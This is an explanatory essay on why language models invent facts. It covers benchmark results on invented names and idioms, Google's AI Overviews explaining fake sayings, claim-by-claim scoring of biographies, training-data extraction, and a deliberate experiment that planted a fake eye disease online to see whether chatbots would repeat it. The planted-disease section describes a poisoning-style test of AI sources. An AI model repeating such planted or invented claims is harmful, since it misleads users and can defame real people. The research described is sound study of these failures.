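Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has excellent results in the first two columns. But the third column shows that it declined more than four fifths of the questions about real subjects, so much of its good record with invented ones comes from declining nearly everything. Declining often doesn't explain all the differences between models. Claude 3 Sonnet declined as many questions about real subjects as the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, yet it accepted more than five times as many invented species and medicines, so the large Llama model was better at telling real subjects from invented ones.

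Size doesn't explain all of the differences either. Llama-3.3-70B has as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B, but it accepted 67 per cent of the invented species and medicines, compared with 41 per cent for the older model. It also declined fewer real questions, 20 per cent against 52. Meta seems to have made the newer model more likely to answer questions in general, including those about things that don't exist.

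Some of these scores make a model look better or worse than it should. Google's Gemma models wouldn't discuss any medicine, real or invented, which counts in their favour here even though it is a refusal on safety grounds and not an abstention. A Claude model, asked about the plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", replied that it was a flowering plant of the genus Koponeniella, native to Mexico, and that it could say no more with confidence. The genus is given in the question, and the species name suggests Mexico because botanists have named many real plants of Baja California after the collector T. S. Brandegee. The model filled a gap with what the name suggested, much as GPT-3 may have done with Leilan.

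### How much a plausible name matters

All thirteen models accepted the recombined species and medicines more often than the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66 per cent of the species and medicines and 19 per cent of the others. One likely reason is that a recombined Latin name follows the rules of real ones and is made of parts that appear in the training data. Another is that people who ask about a Latin species name nearly always mean a real species, however obscure. But the two groups also differ in subject matter, so the gap might have causes unrelated to spelling.

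Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, kept the subject fixed and changed only the name. They invented 200 microbes, fifty by each of four recipes:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

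No microbiologist would mistake Blue Apple for a bacterium, but the best of the Latin names follow all of the field's naming rules. Those rules make even a newly coined name look right, so such names could fool a human reader too.

The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive, not to describe it. Two of the three versions of the question also allowed an answer meaning "I don't know". The leading models answered "intermediate" or "extensive" at most 0.5 per cent of the time, and the weakest did so about 65 per cent of the time. With "limited" answers included, the rates range from about 0.5 to 92 per cent.

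That wider range is unfair to some models, because "limited" was the most modest answer available in the version without "I don't know". Münch and colleagues partly allow for this by giving three points for abstaining, two for "limited", one for "intermediate" and none for "extensive". A larger problem is that claiming extensive knowledge of Blue Apple isn't the same as inventing an account of it. A model might rate its knowledge modestly and then describe the microbe's habitat when asked, or do the reverse. The rates also pool all four recipes, so they show how much models differ but not how much a Latin ending adds.

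The difference between 0.5 and 65 per cent is too large for any of this to explain. By this measure, the best models had almost stopped claiming knowledge of microbes that don't exist, at least when asked about their knowledge. "Can you describe it?" is a harder question because it implies that the microbe exists.

### Made-up idioms

In April 2025 people discovered that Google would explain sayings nobody had ever used. Anyone who searched for a made-up phrase with the word "meaning" added was likely to get an explanation in an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes and Google places above the ordinary search results. Brian Barrett reported on this in *Wired* on 23 April, and *Hallucinated proverbs* (Zwicky, 2025) quotes the opening of his article. The feature described "a loose dog won't surf" as "a playful way of saying that something is not likely to happen". Barrett noted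 that it would also tell users how their gibberish was derived.

Greg Jenner, a Bluesky user, made up the phrase that became famous, "you can't lick a badger twice", to try the trick after someone on another social network, Threads, had noticed it. AI Overviews explained that the phrase meant you can't trick someone a second time after tricking them once. When a reporter made up more phrases for Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Google gave confident meanings for them too, and stated below on the same page that it had found no results for the exact words.

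Google's AI summary gave a decent reading of the new phrase about the badger, since to "lick" someone can mean to beat them, but it falsely called the phrase an idiom. In comments below Slashdot's *Google AI Fabricates Explanations For Nonexistent Idioms* (2025), a summary of the *Wired* report, some readers dismissed the fuss as silly. They argued that someone who asks for an explanation of a phrase should expect to get one, and that people stopped in the street would also try to work out a meaning. That is a fair defense of offering a meaning, but calling a phrase an idiom is a claim about how people speak. A story about how such a phrase arose is worse, because the phrase had no history before someone typed it into a search box that week. The summaries sometimes included links to web pages, which made them look documented.

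The same discussion produced a better test case than its participants intended. One reader wrote a few lines of apparent nonsense that mentioned a hogshead in a duckpond. Another asked an AI system about the phrase, which it cheerfully explained as a "vivid" idiom about clumsiness, reasoning from the size of the barrel and the calm of the pond. The first reader then said that his grandfather had used the expression. In his family a hogshead was a fool, and you could put him anywhere, the less relevant the better. The phrase therefore had a historical origin, though perhaps not a written one. The system came close to the right meaning but gave the wrong history, and the reader judged that it wasn't wrong, but had the wrong reasons.

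Google replied within a day. In a statement printed by Android Authority, a spokesperson said that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, Google's systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and sometimes show an AI Overview to try to give helpful context. The company called such cases "data voids", said they were a problem for every search engine, and said it had made changes to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them. According to Straight Arrow's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, Google spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth also admitted to *Wired* that nonsensical prompts were still likely to produce strange summaries.

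A data void explains why the search found nothing useful, but not why the model went on to write a definition. Ziang Xiao, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, attributed that to the way models predict the next word and to their tendency to please the user. Web access alone doesn't prevent such inventions. AI Overviews could search the web, but when the search found nothing useful, the model still treated the user's phrase as a saying.

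Google had announced limits on AI Overviews for nonsensical queries once before, in 2024. PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* shows that the restrictions worked inconsistently in 2025. When one staff member asked about "Never cook a processor next to your GPU", the system explained it as a humorous warning against pairing a weak processor with a strong graphics card. For a colleague, it explained the same phrase as a humorous warning against repairing graphics cards in the oven. For "Never send an AI to do a human's job", one staff member got a message that no AI Overview was available, while another got an explanation citing Agent Smith from *The Matrix*, who does have a similar line about never sending a human to do a machine's job. When the magazine tried variants of the phrase, the system explained "a man's job" but not "a woman's job".

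Other systems may have done better at the time, according to Slashdot readers. One quoted ChatGPT as saying that "a loose dog won't surf" did not appear in established idiom dictionaries, before it offered a possible meaning. Another reported that Claude didn't recognise the gibberish and asked for context. These are single attempts that people chose to post, so they show only that such answers were possible. Google's feature still invented answers in 2026, on other material. Fowler reports in *Google's AI Search is failing kids* that in a test by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, AI Overviews gave answers to children's homework that were inconsistent or sometimes completely made up.

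The best source of measured rates for made-up idioms is a study of Persian. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) wrote 200 false idioms and proverbs, half by hand and half with GPT-4o, and had native speakers confirm that none was in use. They then asked six models about each phrase twice, once whether it was fake and once whether it was real.

The share of phrases that the models accepted as real depended heavily on the wording of the question. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5 per cent when asked "Is this real?" and 63 per cent when asked "Is this fake?", because it answered "no" to both questions for about three phrases in five. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest, accepting 7.5 per cent with the first question and 21.5 per cent with the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 45 and 78.5 per cent, and Google's Gemma3-27B accepted 72 and 94.5 per cent. Testing a chatbot with a single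 question about a suspicious phrase may therefore measure its tendency to answer "no".

The false idioms were of four kinds. Some were real sayings with one key word changed, and some were real sayings with the meaning reversed. Others copied the structure of a proverb, such as a contrast or a parallel, without borrowing from any particular one, and the rest used rituals, trades or historical figures that often appear in Persian sayings. Models were generally better at spotting the changed words and the cultural references than the reversed meanings and the phrases that had only a proverb's structure. A changed word may be easy to catch because it clashes with the correct version the model has learned, while a well-made proverb that resembles no other has no correct version to clash with. This doesn't explain the reversed sayings, which also have a correct version. Models are more likely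 to accept a phrase that looks authentic, but no simple scale of authenticity predicts which phrases they will accept.

This part of the study contained no real idioms, so a model that called everything fake would have scored highest. Another test makes up for that. Hosseini and colleagues gave the models 200 meanings and asked for a Persian idiom to match each. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which had been among the better models at rejecting false idioms, found a correct one only 7 per cent of the time and gave a literal phrase or made something up 69.5 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had accepted most of the fakes, was right half the time and gave literal or made-up phrases in only 15 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of the six models. Asked for a saying about people who think themselves superior, one model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian saying. The real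 idiom compares such a person to a thread spun separately from the rest.

### Biographies, claim by claim

A biography can be partly true, unlike a claim that an idiom is in use. It may contain fifty statements of which thirty are true, so researchers split it into single claims and check each one. For example, ChatGPT gave a title, a university and a year for Adam Kalai's dissertation. The title and year were wrong, but Kalai did take his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Marking the whole answer wrong would hide the correct claim, which matters because a reader who knows where Kalai studied has a reason to trust the rest.

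Min and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring for biographies in 2023, called it FActScore, and used Wikipedia as the reference. ChatGPT, which couldn't search the web, got 58 per cent of its claims right, and the models they tested did worse on people who were rarely mentioned. Bang and colleagues later applied the method to all kinds of questions that take at least a paragraph to answer, such as a request to describe Datuk Meringgih, a character in the Indonesian novel *Sitti Nurbaya*. One model splits each answer into checkable claims. For each claim, a program finds the five most relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support it.

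If an answer contains *N* claims, and Wikipedia supports *S* of them, its precision is

*P* = *S* / *N*.

Precision alone rewards a model for writing one safe sentence and stopping. The test therefore also measures recall against a target length of *K* claims, which Bang and colleagues set at 32, and combines the two in a harmonic mean:

*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1),  *F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An answer with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and a combined score of 0.67. An answer with four claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.125, so its combined score is 0.22. This ranking is sensible for a reader who wants to know about someone's life, but sixteen unsupported claims may be much worse than a short answer for the person described.

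GPT-4o had the highest precision of the thirteen models, at 71 per cent, and Mistral Nemo the lowest, at 38 per cent. Even in the best model's answers, then, the passages didn't support more than a quarter of the claims on average. Some of those claims may still be true, since the test may have missed the right passage or Wikipedia may not cover the point. The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones in 76.8 per cent of cases, which is good enough for ranking models but not for judging a particular sentence. The questions were also fairly easy, because the test left out the more obscure half of the subjects.

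The 5,000 short questions did include that half. To estimate how obscure a subject was, Bang and colleagues used the links between Wikipedia pages. A page *x* gets the score

*H*(*x*) = Σ 1 / *d*(*y*, *x*),

where the sum runs over all other pages *y*, and *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. This is called harmonic centrality. A page that many others link to directly scores high, and a page at the end of a long chain scores low. The score stands in for how often the subject comes up in training text, which nobody outside the developers can count. The researchers sorted the pages into ten levels and drew 500 from each.

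All the models gave fewer correct answers as the subjects became more obscure. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more mistakes, while Llama-3.1-405B declined to answer more often and made mistakes at a fairly constant rate when it did answer. Llama's pattern is much better for the person asking, because declining to answer at least shows them the limits of the model's knowledge.

However, declining questions also reduces the number of right answers. If a model declines a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *h* of the rest wrong, its share of correct answers is (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*). Per hundred questions, GPT-4o therefore gives about 53 right answers and 43 wrong ones, and Llama-3.1-405B gives about 32 right and 12 wrong. GPT-4o does better if wrong answers do no harm, as in a pub quiz. Llama does better once a wrong answer does more than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer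 does good, as it might with the dates in an obituary.

These models date from 2024, and the best models almost never made up facts about invented microbes, which suggests that newer ones would do better. But the subjects were easier than many that people ask about. Every page came from a collection of Wikipedia articles marked as good quality, so even the most obscure subject had a carefully written article, which most people don't have. Models know much less about a private person with a few mentions online than about anyone in the test. Such a person is still real, so a model that always denied knowing anything about them would sometimes be wrong too.

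### Harm to named people

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, complained that a website called News-USA Today had quoted EFF experts who don't exist. The site, which is unrelated to the newspaper *USA Today*, had quoted five of them within two months, including "Sarah Chen" and "Mikko Kopponen". EFF tried to reach the site through its listed contacts but got no answer. On 9 June, after those attempts, the site published another article, which quoted a non-existent "Jared Cohen" as EFF's executive director.

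EFF didn't establish how the quotes came about, and said that it objected to made-up words and identities whether or not the sites used AI. The articles' subjects suggest automated writing. According to the links in the copy of the complaint that Techdirt published on 22 June, the site had put EFF experts into a story about an Alabama man missing in Japan and another about somebody's 3D model of a video game character. A human forger would have no obvious reason to do this. The experts are confabulations if a model wrote the articles, filling the place where a news story usually has a quote, and lies if a person made them up. A reader or a chatbot retrieving the page would see the same text in either case.

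Articles can also attribute false quotes to real people. In an earlier complaint, from September 2025, EFF described a WebProNews article that quoted EFF employee Eva Galperin on a data breach in Sweden. She had never spoken to the site or given that quote to anyone. EFF wrote to the site and got no reply. On 2 September, the site attributed a statement that contradicted EFF's views to another employee, Corynne McSherry, supposedly from an article in *The Verge* that doesn't seem to exist. Unlike most individuals, an organisation can search its own staff list and publish a correction that people will read.

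In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that involved a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT couldn't open the link he gave it, but it described Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer and accused him of misconduct in that job. Walters had never held the job, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. The journalist never published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he had soon found out that the story was untrue. She also held that Walters had shown neither negligence by OpenAI nor any loss for which he could recover damages.

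## Memorised, copied from a false source, or invented

A chatbot that finds the quote from "Sarah Chen" on News-USA Today and repeats it has copied a falsehood, whether a model or a person first made her up. From the answer alone, the person asking can't tell whether the chatbot copied a falsehood, invented one, or repeated something true that it learned in training. Telling these apart takes other evidence, including evidence of what the model has memorised from its training text.

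### What counts as memorisation

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's parameters, so that the model gives them very high probability. Researchers cannot read these sequences directly from the parameters, so they usually test for memorisation by extraction, which means getting the model to write the text out. They split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and give the model the prefix. Under the strict definition in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), they have extracted the suffix if the model generates it exactly.

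A single changed comma is enough to fail that test, so looser versions accept any continuation within a set distance of the original. But a loose test can also count a passage as memorised when it was merely easy to predict, such as the standard wording of a cookie notice. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) deals with this by scoring the model on text it never trained on. Only scores higher than those for the unseen text count as evidence of memorisation.

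Extraction is much better at proving memorisation than at ruling it out. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that isn't in its context, the passage must be in its parameters in some form. But a model that fails to reproduce a passage may still have memorised it, because a different prompt might have worked.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to set aside the "common" memorisation of familiar phrases, public knowledge and templates, which a model meets in so many places that no single document matters. They asked how a model's predictions would change if one document were missing from its training data. For a document *x*, we can write this as

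mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*x*) | *x* in the training data] − E[*M*(*x*) | *x* left out],

where *M*(*x*) is how accurately a model predicts the text of *x*, and E is the average over models trained on different selections of documents. The first line of a famous novel scores low, because a model that misses one copy will learn the line from the others. An odd claim that appears in a single document scores high, provided that the model learned it at all. The two tests can thus disagree about the same sentence: a famous line is easy to extract and has almost no counterfactual memorisation.

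A model can also learn a fact without memorising the text that states it. It may correctly answer that Winston Smith works at the Ministry of Truth, however the question is phrased, and still be unable to reproduce the page of *1984* that introduces him. Comparing the model's output with the source text won't detect this kind of learning, but asking about the fact in several ways will, if the answer is hard to guess from the question.

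### An extraction study of 200 books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested fourteen models whose developers had released the parameters. They chose 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training and that now features in copyright lawsuits. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over random passages, whereas a court wants to know about a particular book.

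From each book they took a passage of 100 tokens, moved ten characters forward, took another, and went on like this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. For each one they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would write the other 50 exactly:

*p* = *p*₅₁ × *p*₅₂ × … × *p*₁₀₀,

where each factor is the probability that the model gives to the true token once it has all the true tokens before it. A program can get these numbers by running the real passage through the model once, so there is no need to generate thousands of answers and count the matches.

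Small differences in the probability of each token become large when multiplied over fifty tokens. A model that assigns each true token a probability of 99 per cent will write the whole suffix in about six attempts out of ten. At 90 per cent it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 30 per cent it would need around 10²⁶ attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in a thousand, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B reached 35 per cent, so it would produce the exact words about once in three attempts.

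By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. When the researchers gave it the first few words of the Harry Potter book and allowed no randomness in the choice of tokens, the model wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

This is about as strong as evidence of memorisation gets, but it doesn't fully settle where the text came from. Fans quote Harry Potter all over the web, so a match doesn't show whether the model learned a given sentence from Books3 or from a forum. The study also tested only models that continue a text, not chatbots trained to hold a conversation, and most users don't open with 50 tokens of a novel. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares how often models reproduce training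 text when given its opening with how often they do so under more ordinary prompts.

The test has almost no power for short answers. A date or a percentage is only a few tokens long, so a model might well produce it by chance. We therefore have to ask how many other answers would have looked equally plausible.

### Bixonimania: a planted disease

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team put an invented eye condition called bixonimania on the web to see whether language models would pass it on. *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026. The dates and the papers support only part of the story as other outlets retold it, in which she published fake papers and chatbots absorbed them and soon described the disease as real.

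The team began with two posts on the blogging site Medium on 15 March 2024. Dnews' *Ερευνήτρια στη Σουηδία εξαπάτησε την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the *Nature* report, dates the first answers from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini to 13 April. The team submitted its first paper to Preprints.org, a server for studies that haven't been peer reviewed, on 15 April. The paper went online on 26 April, and a second followed on 6 May. Copilot and Gemini therefore can't have taken their first answers from either paper.

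The chatbots may have found the blog posts, or they may have had no source at all. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", which a model could write about nearly any unfamiliar disease without a source. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, models often accepted invented species and medicines that nobody had written about. Gemini gave a more specific answer, attributing the condition to excessive exposure to blue light. But Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that some of the questions were about eyelid discolouration due to blue light, so the questioner may have supplied the cause. A control would have helped, such as a second invented disease that the team kept off the web and asked about in the same words, but the press accounts don't mention one.

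The prevalence figure is much better evidence of copying. On 27 April Perplexity, a search service that uses language models to write answers from web pages, put the prevalence at one person in 90,000. The figure was planted, though it looks like a typical chatbot embellishment. The abstract of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), which had gone online the day before, describes bixonimania as "affecting roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals". A model making up a prevalence could have picked any of dozens of round numbers. The figure may have appeared first in a Medium post whose title asked how many people suffer from bixonimania, but it would still have come from the team. The May paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), calls the condition very rare and gives no figure.

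A day is far too short for a company to train a model on a paper and release that model, so Perplexity must have found the number by searching. The news site Dagens, however, writes that the material "was absorbed into datasets used by AI systems". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she built the experiment around Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training, though she also mentions live web access. Later models may well have trained on the papers, but the answers from April 2024 don't show this. To find out, someone would have to ask a model with its web search turned off.

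Some of what the chatbots wrote isn't in the papers. Gemini advised people to see an eye doctor, advice that appears in neither paper and is probably the caution that chatbots add to many health answers. ChatGPT told users whether their own symptoms fitted the condition, which required applying a description to a new case. Some press accounts list sore and itchy eyes among the symptoms, but the papers describe only a pink discoloration of the eyelids. The soreness could come from the blog posts, a chatbot or a journalist.

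More strikingly, the chatbots left out the signs that the papers were fake. In the April paper's results, its accuracy is described as "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". The participants in the May paper are "fifty made-up individuals". The funding comes from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the April paper includes thanks to a professor at The Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The chatbots may not have received these passages, because neither abstract contains an admission and search tools often pass only an abstract or a short extract to the model. It isn't clear which parts they received, so it may be unfair to conclude, as many commentators did, that models can't recognise an obvious joke.

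In some tests Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without naming the disease. The chatbot suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, asked about screens, and arrived at bixonimania only when little else was left. The delay is mildly reassuring for patients. But the appearance of the word is strong evidence of a source, since a model would hardly come up with it on its own.

People copied the false source too. An article by researchers in India in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited the fake work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Anyone who checked a chatbot's answer could then find a journal article that supported it. NDTV takes the citation as a sign that the researchers relied on references from AI, but the researchers could equally have found the preprint with an ordinary search and cited it without reading it. *Cureus* retracted the article in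 March 2026. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the May paper, which had appeared under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024).

Newer models became more doubtful. Fanpage.it's *Il caso della bixonimania, la malattia inesistente* reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT described the condition as probably an invented, marginal or pseudoscientific label. However, Dagens reports that the same system could accept or reject the disease depending on how the question was worded. Many articles about the hoax have appeared since the *Nature* report, so a chatbot that gets it right today may just be copying from better pages.

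### Gustav the hippo: an invention becomes a source

Osmanovic Thunström planted her false source on purpose. An Anthropic employee who posts as zswitten (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, created one by accident while teaching people how to avoid false answers.

In June 2023 a colleague of zswitten made a slide for a public tutorial on writing prompts. It showed that a model invents less if the prompt gives it "an out", or permission to say it doesn't know. The example question was about the heaviest hippo of all time, and the invented answer was Gustav, a 9,000-pound hippo at the Munich Zoo. In August, before presenting the slide, zswitten searched the web and found no trace of Gustav or of any other hippo described as the heaviest ever.

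Around Thanksgiving someone suggested changing the slide, because a page on a website called American Oceans appeared to show that the heaviest hippo did exist. Archived copies showed that the page was new that autumn, and further down it contradicted itself by giving the record to a hippo called Bertie. Meanwhile, a Medium article had reused Anthropic's slides with a new answer from a model, in which the hippo was called Humphrey. zswitten concludes that somebody fed the Medium article to a language model, which wrote up the sample error as a fact. Nobody from the website has confirmed this inference from the dates and content, but the lack of search results in August makes it a good one.

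Amazon's assistant Alexa then cited American Oceans when people asked for the heaviest hippo. For some months Google answered with a hippo called Hubert and cited Anthropic's prompting guide. A newer model had produced that name when Anthropic reran the guide's example, and the guide included it to show what a model should not do. Google's answer left out that warning, much as the chatbots repeated bixonimania without mentioning Sideshow Bob.

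The model probably combined a real animal's name with a superlative that belonged to no animal in its training text. A famous giant crocodile is called Gustav, and real hippos called Humphrey and Bertie have been in the news for other reasons. By May 2025 Google's AI Overview no longer gave a name but still placed the heaviest hippo in Germany. When zswitten asked Claude Opus 4 five times without web search, it answered correctly every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 still made up an answer in the Claude app.

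A model can thus invent an answer about Gustav in June and accurately report it from a web page in December. The December citation is real, so checking it would only reinforce the error. A reader can tell that the hippo is invented from the page's date and the lack of any older source.

### Sorting an answer

The table gives the main possibilities for an answer that a model writes without searching the web. Two of the examples are hypothetical.

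| Answer | Example | Evidence that would place it here |
|---|---|---|
| True and memorised | Llama 3.1 70B continues a page of *1984* word for word | A long exact match from a model whose developer trained it on the book |
| False and memorised | A model trained on the April paper gives the prevalence of bixonimania as one in 90,000 (hypothetical) | The same false detail in a training document, and a different answer from a model trained without that document |
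| True but guessed | A chatbot that doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday happens to give the right day (hypothetical) | Different dates on other attempts, and results no better than chance for similar people |
| False and invented | Llama 4 Scout gives Kalai's thesis as "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | The real title page, and no training document with the false title |
| Real fragments joined into a false whole | Gustav, the record-breaking hippo of the Munich Zoo | Documents that contain each part, and none older than the answer that joins them |

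Perplexity's answer about bixonimania is similar to the "false and memorised" case, except that the false detail was in the context and not in the parameters. The user sees the same result either way, but the difference matters to the developer, because removing a page from a search index is far easier than removing a fact from a trained model.

Evidence that no document contains a claim is the hardest to get. Outsiders can search the training data of a few open models, but for the leading commercial ones they can only search the public web, which only partly overlaps with the training data. A search may also miss a paraphrase of the claim.

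The last two rows overlap, since nearly every invention uses real parts. For example, "boosting" and "online algorithms" in ChatGPT's version of the thesis title are real topics in machine learning. Calling an answer a combination of fragments is informative only when the fragments are specific enough to trace, like a crocodile called Gustav. Leilan also belongs somewhere in this overlap, with her real game, possible archaeological site and imaginary cult in Uruk.

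### Why a fact loses its source

A model can have a fact right and still invent the reference for it. Ordinary pretraining makes this likely, because it lowers the quantity

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* in a training passage and the sum runs over the whole passage. Only the tokens count. The author, the date and the web address affect the result only if they are part of the text and near enough for the model to process them along with the fact. In a long report, the title may be forty pages away.

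Training also combines the effects of many documents. Suppose a thousand pages mention that Inanna was the patron goddess of Uruk. Each page shifts the parameters slightly toward that answer. The model retains the sum of these shifts but has no list of each page's contribution, so it can't later use one to identify the pages.

A reference to an obscure article, on the other hand, may occur in only a handful of bibliographies, and every part of it has to be right. The model has seen the form of a reference millions of times, with surnames, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers. When someone asks for a source, it can easily fill that form with likely names. The May paper on bixonimania shows how little the form proves. Three of its nine references have the disease in their titles and give volume and page numbers, although the disease doesn't exist.

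Models do better with famous works because thousands of texts name them next to the facts they established. A chatbot may correctly cite Watson and Crick's 1953 article for the structure of DNA without having trained on any of it. The citation is a good answer for someone who wants the historical origin of the discovery, but it isn't evidence of where the model got its statement, which could be any number of textbooks and encyclopedia pages.

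Developers can try to keep the link between content and its source during training. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a two-stage method. In pretraining, every document gets a unique identifier, so that the model can learn which identifier goes with which content. The researchers then tune the model on example questions whose answers include the identifier of the supporting document.

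The test questions are about documents that were in the pretraining data but not in the tuning examples. The model therefore can't answer them by memorising pairs of questions and identifiers during tuning, and has to use a link it learned in pretraining.

Such a method can't be added to a finished model by changing its instructions, because the identifiers have to be there when the model learns the content. The model also writes an identifier token by token, so it can presumably get one wrong. Even a correct identifier would only show which text the content came from. For the prevalence of bixonimania, a perfect system would point to the April paper, but the user would still have to find out that the paper was a hoax.

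### Are memorisation and confabulation opposites?

A model that recites *1984* seems to be doing the opposite of one that makes up a thesis title, because only the first has a stored text to draw on. The alternative view is that both reconstruct an answer in the same way and differ only in how much the training text constrains the result.

The second view has a good deal in its favour. A model calculates a probability for each token whether it is reciting or inventing. The probability of generating an exact suffix can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Cooper and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious where to draw the line between the extremes. They chose 0.1 per cent to avoid false positives, and another threshold would have classified many passages differently.

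Looking for exact matches may also miss much of what a model has memorised. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes recent research moving away from string matching, and reports clear signs of memorisation even in tasks that seem to require reasoning. It also mentions a proposed law that memorisation, measured by the number of edits between the model's version and the original, changes steadily with how unpredictable the text is. If the law holds, the change from accurate recall to paraphrase and error is gradual.

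Human memory offers a parallel. Kopelman's patient C remembered his old job as an aircraft technician but placed it in the wrong decade, so it would be odd to class his answer as only a memory or only false.

But a difference of degree can be very large. A model doesn't recite 50 tokens of Orwell by luck, and the counterfactual test separates the extremes well. If a developer removed every copy of *1984* from the training data, the recitation would disappear, because it depends on that one text. Llama would probably still invent a title for Kalai's thesis if the developer removed any other thesis, or any hundred, because the invention depends a little on each of very many texts.

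The two words also differ in meaning, since "memorised" describes how far particular training text determines an answer, while "confabulated" describes an invention that fills a gap in knowledge. A memorised falsehood is therefore not a confabulation, and an answer that a model correctly works out from facts it has learned is neither memorised nor confabulated. So the continuous scale better describes how models produce text, but the distinction is still worth making for any particular claim.

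The distinction between memorised, copied and invented text often has to be made within a single answer. Since each token depends on those before it, a model can begin a little-known poem from memory, reach a line that it barely learned, and carry on in the same metre with words of its own, so that the result looks like one poem to the reader.

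## Why training leads models to invent answers

When a model completes a partly memorised poem with lines that appear in no document, errors in the training text can't explain those lines. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead models to invent things even if every sentence in the training text were true, and that post-training doesn't fix this because the usual tests reward guessing. The pretraining claim is a theorem about idealised models, while the post-training claim is an argument about incentives and has less direct evidence.

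### From judging statements to writing them

The theorem links writing true statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Take all the plausible statements of one kind, such as statements of people's birthdays. Let *V* be the set of valid ones and *E* the set of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of statement *x* in the kind of text the model trains on, which by assumption contains no errors, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the trained model writes it. The model's error rate is then

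err = *q*(*E*),

its total probability of writing any of the errors.

To test judgment, we take a mixture in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from *p* and half are errors picked at random from *E*. We don't ask the model for a verdict but read one off its probabilities. A statement passes if *q*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and fails otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of the mixture that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is that

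err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The proof adds two kinds of mistake. Suppose the rule passes a share *a* of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model writes one of them at least a share *a* of the time. Suppose the rule also fails valid statements that make up a share *b* of the text. A calibrated model gives failed statements a total probability of about *b*. Each failed statement has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and errors account for the rest. The error rate is therefore at least *a* + *b*, less the corrections. Half of the mixture is valid and half is not, so err_iiv equals (*a* + *b*)/2, which explains the factor of two.

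Suppose a model has never come across a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 of the dates are wrong, the rule's threshold is 1/364, which is just above 1/365, so the rule marks every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. With two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know") and δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7 per cent.

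A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance. The theorem needs only a crude version of this. If *A* is the set of statements that pass,

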